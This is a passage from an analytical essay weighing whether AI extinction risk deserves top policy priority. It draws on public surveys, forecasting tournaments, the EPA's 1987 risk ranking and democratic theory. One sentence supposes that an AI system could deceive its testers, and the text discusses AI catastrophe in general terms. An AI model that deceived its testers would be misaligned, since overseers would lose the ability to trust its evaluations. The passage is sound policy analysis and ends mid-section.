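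The format had the opposite effect on climate change, which 58% named unprompted but only 38% chose from the list. People chose fewer causes from YouGov's list, which would lower most percentages, so the rise for AI is more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Either way, the 9% understates how many people find the danger plausible, and it doesn't measure how probable anyone thinks it is.

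People who object to ranking AI highly don't necessarily think it's safe. In the June 2023 survey, 26% of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others argued that different threats were more imminent.

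Still, the specialist shouldn't take much comfort from the median of 15%, because people who answer in percentages may not have a clear sense of what the numbers imply, as Rethink Priorities warned. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked members of the public for odds such as 1 in 1,000 instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and an employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers.

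If the 15% median shifted in the same way, it would become about 1 in 7 million. Giving that figure a weight of 0.2 in the pool would lower the specialist's estimate from 10% to about 0.7%, whereas pooling with the percentage answer raised it to 11%. She should give very little weight to an opinion that changes this much with the form of the question.

### The forecasters who weren't persuaded

A more serious challenge comes from superforecasters, people who have consistently made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

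The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-range questions they asked participants to predict what the other participants would say, and rewarded those who predicted best. They call this reciprocal scoring. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

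| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction, best fifth at reciprocal scoring | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The experts put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

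Superforecasters are much more plausible peers for the specialist than survey respondents are, because they had time to consider the arguments and have shown general forecasting skill. If she gives their 0.38% estimate equal weight with her own 10%, hers falls to about 2%. That is a much larger cut than she would make for a public estimate of 1% at a weight of 0.2. The median AI expert's estimate would fall from 3% to about 1.1%. The same rule applies to superforecasters, so the median superforecaster should nearly triple her estimate, also to about 1.1%.

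A specialist who accepted the superforecasters' figures would still have some reason to put AI first. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), though they ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%, as a cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, apparently because they thought AI was dangerous and efforts to prevent its risks were underfunded.

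The last row of the table seems to give the skeptics only weak support. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates, but only five AI experts were in the top fifth. Superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have talked about forecasting with one another for years. Predicting the answers of people they know well isn't clearly a sign that they are better at judging existential risk.

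### Who underestimated AI progress?

The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. For AI, it gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
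|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens one of their reasons for doubting extinction, since some participants had argued that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time to cause it. But timing explains only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and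 the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the dispute must be about what such systems would do, or what people would let them do.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The most and least worried participants in the tournament agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two sides expect much the same things in the next few years, what happens in those years won't help much in judging which of them is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, in which 11 AI skeptics,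 nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed so strongly.

The educated members of the public whom the Institute tested did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd, so their estimates should get a low weight in the pooling formula. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts did raise accuracy by about one standard deviation, as Condorcet's reasoning suggests, but those participants had worked on the questions.

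Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best system to solve 33% of the problems in a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems.

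The public expects slower progress than the experts do. In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts, and 2037 for the public. The public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model exceeded that by six minutes in a measurement published on May 8. Nine months after first estimating AI's impact on society by 2040, panelists estimated it again. Superforecasters raised their figures most, and the public hardly changed theirs.

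In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public thus gave a much lower probability than superforecasters to an event that might kill only 50 people, even though Rethink Priorities' respondents had thought extinction about forty times as likely as the tournament's superforecasters did. The samples and years differ, but these answers don't seem to reflect a settled public view of the danger.

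The experts' estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Experts also attribute roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow case and about two thirds in the rapid case. So a member of the public who ranks AI below other threats may agree with the experts about the slow case and simply expect slow progress. On the evidence so far, AI has progressed faster than that.

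### Who becomes a specialist?

People who think AI will probably be harmless rarely make a career of preventing AI catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 equally able people study the arguments. Seven hundred conclude that the risk is 1%, 200 that it is 5%, and 100 that it is 20%. Half of the most worried group goes to work in the field, along with 1% of everyone else. The field then has 59 members, 50 of whom think the risk is 20%. A specialist would find that most of her colleagues agree with each other, although the median person who studied the arguments put the risk at 1%.

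There is some evidence of such filtering. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, has promoted work on AI risk for years. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. In a wider critique of the field, the scholars Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp also object that it is unrepresentative of humanity.

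A public lecture can filter people just as strongly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Before he spoke, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which explains some of the difference but surely not all.

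After the event, the audience's median estimate rose to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to prove much, and Soares heads an institute that campaigns on the danger. But the pattern should make specialists somewhat wary of how easily the case persuades people who are hearing it for the first time.

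People join a field for good reasons as well as bad ones. Volcanologists worry about volcanoes more than most people do, but that doesn't mean volcanoes are safe. If people became AI risk specialists because they understood the evidence better, discounting their views would mean ignoring that evidence. AI researchers aren't a neutral comparison either because, as Kestin and Soares note, their choice of career may bias them toward lower estimates. However, volcanologists can learn from eruptions that they have exaggerated, whereas nothing comparable has tested anyone's estimate of extinction risk from AI.

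So the specialist should discount her colleagues' agreement heavily and her own reading of the arguments much less. She is missing the opinions of people who studied the case carefully and weren't persuaded, and most survey respondents aren't among them. The tournament's superforecasters are probably the nearest substitute. They may also be biased, since people who do well at short-range forecasting learn that dramatic change is rare, and that expectation led them to underestimate AI progress.

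### Earlier predictions of doom

Small groups have long predicted the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected it on October 22, 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A skeptic can reasonably base her initial estimate on that record. If she gives a new prediction of catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance (odds of 1 to 999), then to raise that to 10% she would need evidence about 111 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the arguments about AI would have to be very good to provide that alone.

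Failed predictions of disasters short of extinction remain a fair reason for caution. A famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have left plenty of survivors to confirm that he was right. Failed predictions of extinction don't show how dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

The better reply is that the skeptic's starting figure depends on which past groups the skeptic chose to compare with AI specialists. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were also a small group, and they were right. AI specialists, like those engineers, describe a mechanism that others can examine, but they also lack any past case to point to, as Miller's followers did. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much each comparison should count, so the starting figure could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 1,000.

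Miller named a date, and he was proved wrong when it passed. If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence against someone who gave extinction a 10% chance, since she already thought survival was much more likely. Outsiders can fairly ask her for predictions that can be checked sooner. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

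## Is it consistent to overrule the public both when it fears too much and when it fears too little?

Someone can consistently want experts to overrule the public both when it fears nuclear power too much and when it fears AI too little, as long as the same reason applies in both cases. It is harder to defend siding with experts on one and the public on the other. A man who thinks public dread of reactors should give way to accident statistics, but that AI belongs low on the government's list because voters put it there, is using expert estimates only when they reassure him. A woman who defends a town's right to refuse a reactor, however safe engineers think it is, but wants ministers to act on AI whatever voters think, has the opposite problem of following experts only when they are worried.

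Genetically modified crops raise the same difficulty. In 2015, the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of the members of a large American scientific association considered such food safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Someone who wants governments to follow the scientists seems committed to letting experts overrule the public on AI too, while someone who sides with the wary majority seems committed to accepting the public's low ranking of AI.

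Mixed positions may still be right despite this symmetry challenge, but anyone who holds one needs to explain how the cases differ, and preferring one of the outcomes isn't enough.

### The EPA ranks its own problems

The best-known evidence that the public errs in both directions comes from *Unfinished Business* (1987), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report that compared 31 environmental problems. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis office, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). About 75 managers and experts worked for nine months in four groups covering cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility. Each group ranked the problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. They deliberately ignored whether the risks were voluntary or fairly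 distributed.

Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, ranked high for both kinds of health risk, while hazardous waste sites ranked medium or low. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the results with polls from 1984 to 1986 in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The public ranked chemical waste disposal first among 15 problems, indoor air pollution tenth, and global warming last. The staff had ranked global warming high for its effects on ecosystems and welfare.

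Morgenstern claimed that the EPA's priorities "appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". That is a little weaker than saying EPA spending followed public fear, which people sometimes cite the study as proving. Allen called the comparison with the polls rough. Fear also wasn't the only cause of the agency's priorities. According to GAO, Congress's investigative agency, the EPA took its powers from about a dozen statutes with different standards, which left it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another.

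The mismatch also did not prove that the effort was in the wrong place. A problem could look small because the EPA was already working hard on it, as Morgenstern thought was true of industrial pollution in rivers, though waste sites looked small even without a long history of spending. The study also left out the cost of reducing each risk. A government that wants to save lives needs to know how much danger the next million dollars would remove, and a large danger may be very hard to reduce. The EPA's outside scientific advisers therefore recommended in *Reducing Risk* (1990) that the agency target the best opportunities to reduce risk. AI risk specialists who set budget priorities by the size of the danger alone leave out how much of it the money would remove.

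### What does misplaced fear cost?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, used findings like these to explain why regulation fails. He argued that public alarm pushes Congress to overreact, regulators then write inconsistent rules based on uncertain science, and the visible uncertainty alarms the public further. His example of a toxic waste site in New Hampshire is described in Zubler's 1994 review of the book. An extra $9.3 million was spent cleaning the soil until children could safely eat it for 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp where no children were eating soil, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 without the cleanup.

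Breyer also cited evidence that the public worried too little about radon. He proposed a small, insulated group of career civil servants who would compare risks across agencies and bring some order to the government's priorities. He was willing to overrule the public whether it worried too much or too little, and for the same reason. At his confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist", but that objection concerns who should have authority and doesn't show that Breyer was inconsistent.

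*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) compared published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. In a follow-up, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that the existing pattern of spending on 185 of these measures, which Graham called "statistical murder", saved 60,200 fewer American lives a year than the same money could save if it went to the most cost-effective ones.

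The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who had opposed Graham's appointment to a senior White House post, attacked this league table in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). The EPA had never carried out 79 of the follow-up's 90 environmental measures. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures, so they must have counted spending on at least 59 rules that never took effect. Tengs replied that the experts she interviewed thought such measures might be partly in use without a rule. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. If nobody is spending the money, it can't be redirected to save lives elsewhere. Some measures also appeared several times, and controls on one kind of phosphorus plant appeared five times.

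Her criticism only partly undercuts the wide differences in cost, but it greatly weakens the case against the EPA. Less than 2% of the gain, or at most about 1,200 lives a year, came from moving money within the agency.

The table also counted only deaths prevented, and it discounted future years of life by 5% a year. Heinzerling notes that at that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years matter less than one death today. A specialist who uses such a table to argue against spending on toxic waste can't consistently rank AI first because of what distant generations would lose if humanity went extinct.

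### Four cases

Nuclear power and hazardous waste are standard examples of risks the public fears more than experts do, while radon and pandemics are examples of risks for which the public demands less protection than experts recommend.

| Case | What experts said | What policy did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (public more worried) | Far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal | Almost no new American reactors for decades; Germany closed its last ones in 2023 | More coal burned in Germany, at an estimated cost of 1,100 lives a year |
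| Hazardous waste (public more worried) | Serious at some sites, medium or low for the whole country | Large cleanup programs | Some wasteful cleanups, but later evidence of birth defects near uncleaned sites |
| Indoor radon (public less worried) | 5,000 to 20,000 American lung cancer deaths a year | Information and voluntary testing | Widespread apathy; an EPA estimate of 21,000 deaths a year in 2003 |
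| Pandemic preparedness (public less worried) | A severe pandemic sooner or later | More money after each outbreak, then neglect | COVID-19, with about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 |

The experts' judgment on nuclear power holds up fairly well. The German figure is from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, who estimated in 2019 how power plants would have run if Germany had kept the reactors it shut after the Fukushima accident. American utilities, though, had already stopped ordering reactors because of high costs and slow growth in demand, so public fear isn't entirely to blame there.

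The experts may have been too relaxed about hazardous waste. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) compared births within two kilometers of waste sites with births slightly farther away, before and after cleanup. They linked uncleaned sites to a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects. The EPA staff had standard methods for estimating cancer but had to improvise for other illnesses, so they were most likely to miss harms like birth defects.

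Radon is the clearest case of the public not responding when experts were right. The EPA had no power to regulate the air in private houses, so it encouraged people to test their homes. New Jersey officials expected a flood of requests for help, but Ann Fisher reported in EPA Journal that very few residents had even considered testing. In Maine, as many people with low readings as with high ones were acting to reduce their radon, so some paid to remove a tiny risk while others ignored a serious one.

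Experts were also right about the threat of a pandemic, but they misjudged which countries were ready for it. In September 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. A month later, the Global Health Security Index rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

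All four cases are famous partly because of how they ended. In 1976, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Roughly one in 100,000 people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, because of the vaccine.

### Always follow expert estimates

This rule is the easiest to defend against the charge of inconsistency. It would have shifted effort from waste sites to radon and done well on pandemics and nuclear power. It would have done badly in 1976 and perhaps on birth defects.

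It also treats an estimate of risk as a recommendation. However highly the EPA's staff ranked radon, the ranking gave the agency no authority over people's basements. Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA and commissioned the ranking, said that comparative risk couldn't be the only factor in the agency's budget, because the law, costs and available technology mattered too.

One argument for overruling the public in both cases is that its two errors have the same source. *Behavioral Public Choice* holds that people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. If so, it is consistent to correct both errors. But the same work argues that regulators' own calculations overstate small risks. The theory also fits AI badly, since the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, 15%, is higher than many specialists would give.

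### Experts on facts, the public on values

Suppose, for illustration, that waste sites kill 500 Americans a year and radon kills 10,000. People who accepted both figures could still rank waste first if they gave each death from waste more than 20 times the weight of a death from radon, perhaps because companies dumped the waste, while radon occurs naturally. That weight isn't absurd compared with Starr's estimate that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones.

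Some evidence suggests that people were making a judgment of this kind. In the polls that Allen used, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem, but only 16% thought any toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, wrote in the same issue of EPA Journal that Americans had come to see pollution as evil, not just harmful. A government that let experts estimate the deaths and the public decide how to weigh them could reasonably have spent more on waste than the staff's ranking implied.

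The rule fails when experts' numbers already include value judgments, as the 5% discount rate did. Morgenstern admitted that the EPA didn't know whether to care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or more stomach illness now. Someone has to settle such questions before health risks can be put in a single ranking, and the experts usually do so without asking anyone.

Pandemics show a different weakness in public rankings. Before 2020, most people had hardly thought about pandemics, let alone weighed the warnings and decided that other things mattered more. An official who mistook this inattention for a considered judgment would have had no reason to restock the masks used up in the 2009 flu pandemic, and the American government largely didn't restock them. Low attention to AI could easily mislead an official in the same way.

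### Lean toward caution

Someone who defends public fear of reactors and still wants action on AI can argue that neglecting a real danger is worse than protecting against a false one. If the first mistake kills millions and the second wastes some money, governments should act whenever either the experts or the public are seriously worried. Suppose protection costs *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cause losses of *L*. Protection is worthwhile if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, so a very small *d* is enough when *L* is enormous.

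But *C* can also include lives. Germany's caution about reactors exposed people to more coal smoke. Breyer described sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths every year, or ten for every life saved, because they encouraged burning the waste.

Suppose a delay in developing advanced AI would postpone medical advances and so lead to a million deaths, while an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. Lowering it by 1 in 1,000 would save eight million lives on average and lowering it by 1 in 100,000 would save only 80,000, but nobody can measure differences that small.

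Counting future generations makes *L* larger and the threshold lower, but then almost any measure with a remote chance of preventing extinction passes the test, including measures against dangers that even AI risk specialists consider far-fetched. The principle is stronger when applied to reversibility, because a government can end a pause that turns out to be needless but can't undo an extinction. Even so, a pause also does irreversible harm if people die waiting for treatments it delays.

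### Consent to impose a risk, but not to protect against one

One can also defend both a town's refusal of a reactor and action on AI by appealing to consent. A company that builds a reactor exposes its neighbors to danger, so their objection counts even if they exaggerate the risk, and a company that builds dangerous AI exposes everyone. A government that stops either company doesn't expose anyone to danger, so it needs no special permission. On this view, the public's low ranking of AI is irrelevant, because worrying more about food prices doesn't mean people have agreed to the risk from AI.

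Protecting people can also impose burdens on them, and sometimes it damages their health. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign paralyzed some people who would otherwise have been fine. When Germany closed its nuclear plants, nobody asked the people living downwind of busier coal plants whether they accepted the extra pollution. A law requiring repairs to houses with high radon would make owners pay for protection against a gas that no one imposed on them. Most of radon's victims have also smoked, which greatly multiplies the danger, and some might say the risk was theirs to take.

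If protective measures with serious side effects also require consent, a government must again weigh one imposition against another. If imposing a risk requires the consent of everyone exposed to it, hardly anyone could build a power station or drive a car.

The principle is also little help in setting priorities. It may justify restrictions on a company that endangers others, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to spend the next $10 million on AI oversight or on vaccines, since both protect people.

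### Do the experts agree with one another?

Radon researchers could count deaths, first among uranium miners and later among people exposed at home. In 2005, Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies with more than 7,000 lung cancer patients and found that the risk rose steadily with the amount of radon in a house. Even with the miners' data, the EPA's highest estimate in 1987 was four times its lowest. For extinction from AI, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold, even comparing only the two groups' medians. There is also less agreement about who counts as an expert on AI risk. A government that trusted superforecasters over specialists might conclude that the public's estimate of AI extinction was far too high.

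Other expert estimates at the EPA more closely resembled those for AI. Morgenstern said that the whole project represented expert opinion rather than objective analysis. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. They had to judge whether the 30 were the worst or just the first that anyone had studied. Specialists who reason from today's AI systems to much more capable ones face a similar problem, but they have no data on any of the more capable systems.

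Global warming is a more encouraging precedent for AI specialists. The EPA's staff ranked it high when the public ranked it last, and the staff were right to take it seriously. Allen thought the public had overlooked it because its effects lay in the future, it had no single culprit, and few people had heard of it. He expected concern to rise as people learned more, and it did. But climate scientists could already measure carbon dioxide in the air and understood the physics of how it traps heat. AI specialists have no comparably good theory of what an advanced system would do.

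A government can treat these cases differently and still be consistent if it always gives experts more weight the better their evidence is. It could then overrule the public firmly on radon and more tentatively on AI. Even a tentative decision to overrule the public can justify some action. Morgenstern suspected that when a serious problem has received little effort, first steps such as research and public education are usually the most cost-effective, though he admitted that his office hadn't done the analysis. For AI, this supports funding better tests of dangerous capabilities well before it supports a ban whose benefits the experts dispute.

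## Is it undemocratic for experts to set priorities the public does not share?

It isn't undemocratic for AI risk specialists to rank AI first, or to spend their careers persuading other people to agree. It is undemocratic for them to force that priority on people who never gave them the power to do so. Good evidence doesn't give them that power, because someone can be correct about a danger and still have no right to tax her neighbors to prevent it.

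If expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to set priorities, answering a poll doesn't either. When a thousand respondents rank AI eleventh among threats, a minister who departs from their ranking hasn't necessarily defied the voters.

### Knowing best

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff uses "epistocracy" to mean rule by the people who know best. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

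Estlund thinks authority over others needs a justification that all qualified points of view could accept, and he counts every view as qualified unless it is crazy or vicious. Experts rarely have such a justification, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund considered giving extra votes to college graduates or economists. He argued that even if he trusted them himself, some reasonable citizens could doubt them, and that this was enough to rule the scheme out. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he added that educated people may share an unnoticed bias that outweighs what they learned. A citizen could reasonably suspect this of AI risk specialists, many of whom work in the same few places.

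Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better justification for authority than "because there are more of us". That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund doesn't think they do. He accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate. On his theory, a vote has authority because reasonable people could accept voting as a procedure that does better than chance, much as they accept a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong.

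The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a different argument, which Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that expertise isn't enough to justify power over others, but he thinks incompetence can be enough to disqualify someone from holding it. A defendant can object to a jury that slept through the evidence without claiming the right to choose the verdict himself. This gives a minister some reason to disregard public estimates of extinction risk that change a millionfold depending on how the question is asked, but it doesn't entitle specialists to decide in the public's place.

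*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, argues that Estlund hasn't ruled out every kind of expert rule, but offers a different reason to be cautious about it. The available options may depend on who is choosing. For example, AI companies might report accidents honestly to an elected government but hide them from a committee of specialists whose authority they rejected. The committee could then choose the best option it had and still get a worse result than the politicians would.

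A survey fails Estlund's test more clearly than an election does. Almost no citizens had a say in Pew's pre-election survey, Pew chose the issues, and respondents had no reason to think they were deciding anything. In an election, every citizen may vote, and voters can later remove the people they elected.

### Guardians and delegates

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, made the classic modern case against guardianship, Plato's idea of rule by a small group with superior knowledge. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to guardians. He developed the argument in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need technical knowledge, he argued, but they would also need to know which ends are worth pursuing, and to pursue them even when this conflicted with their own interests.

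A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but she can't work out from physics how many deaths a country should risk to deter an invasion. An AI engineer may know better than anyone how a system could deceive its testers, but she is only one citizen among many in judging whether making that less likely is worth giving up five years of faster medical research.

Dahl didn't object to relying on experts. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut can still refuse the operation or find another surgeon, and voters can delegate on similar terms. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can itself put better-informed people in charge, so people don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. They say this form of expert rule avoids Estlund's objections, presumably because everyone keeps an equal vote and nobody has to accept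 a ranking of citizens by wisdom.

Legislators generally set a central bank's goal, such as stable prices, and its economists choose the interest rate, however unpopular it is. Legislators could likewise set a goal for an AI agency and let its staff decide how to meet it. The staff could then worry more about AI than voters do without usurping anyone's power.

### Is a ranking an aim or a means?

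Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, proposes in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade one off against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens don't need to understand monetary policy to say how much unemployment they would accept to bring prices down.

The question "Which threat comes first?" is about both. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programs, and its experts produce the following estimates, which are invented for illustration.

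| Program | Expected deaths prevented in the next 30 years | Reduction in the chance of extinction this century |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| AI oversight | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Pandemic preparedness is four times as good as AI oversight if citizens want to save as many lives as possible over the next 30 years, but AI oversight is ten times as good if they mainly want to avoid extinction. Experts can make both comparisons. An adviser who shows the minister only the one about extinction has chosen the aim herself instead of leaving that choice to citizens.

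A poll ranking doesn't determine what policy should aim for, because it mixes people's values with their beliefs about the numbers. The minister should respect those values but correct mistaken beliefs, according to Christiano's division of labor.

The division isn't always clear, because people often discover how much they want something only when they learn what they would have to give up for it. Citizens also can't easily check whether experts are pursuing the aims they chose. For this, Christiano relies on people who share some of the experts' knowledge, such as politicians who understand enough economics to question an economist. It's unclear how many politicians understand enough about AI to question AI experts.

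### The techno-utopian approach

Researchers who command nobody can still influence a government's aims through the way they define a problem. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made this criticism of the field that studies existential risk, and they repeated it in a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (2024). They call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach and say that it rests on three beliefs:

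- Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human, with longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being, so that a larger happy population is better than a smaller one.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to do whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future.

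Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every researcher holds all three, but they find much of this outlook in the field's best-known books and papers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, defined existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential for desirable future development. One of his examples is a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. On this definition, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as it would in a nuclear war that killed everyone.

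Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then decide what that potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to an undefined potential. They argue that in practice Ord fills the gap with techno-utopian values. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though someone who cares most about virtue or equality might not. They also think values affect his policy advice, because he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development.

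Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are unusual is suggestive but indirect. They cite one survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes total utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. But philosophers aren't the public, and people can agree with an association's ideas without joining it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They also accept that an unrepresentative view can be true, and object mainly to relying on one such view when nobody is sure which values are right.

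They propose that researchers study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is worth having. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and bring in people with different values. Their boldest proposal is that policy recommendations go through deliberative assemblies and wait until ordinary citizens approve them.

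That wouldn't make a poll ranking decisive, because the proposal depends on citizens discussing the issue first. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field favors speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, but they also expect citizens to be more cautious than governments. Citizens who took part might demand stricter limits on AI than Ord does while caring much less about settling space.

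### Does the priority need those values?

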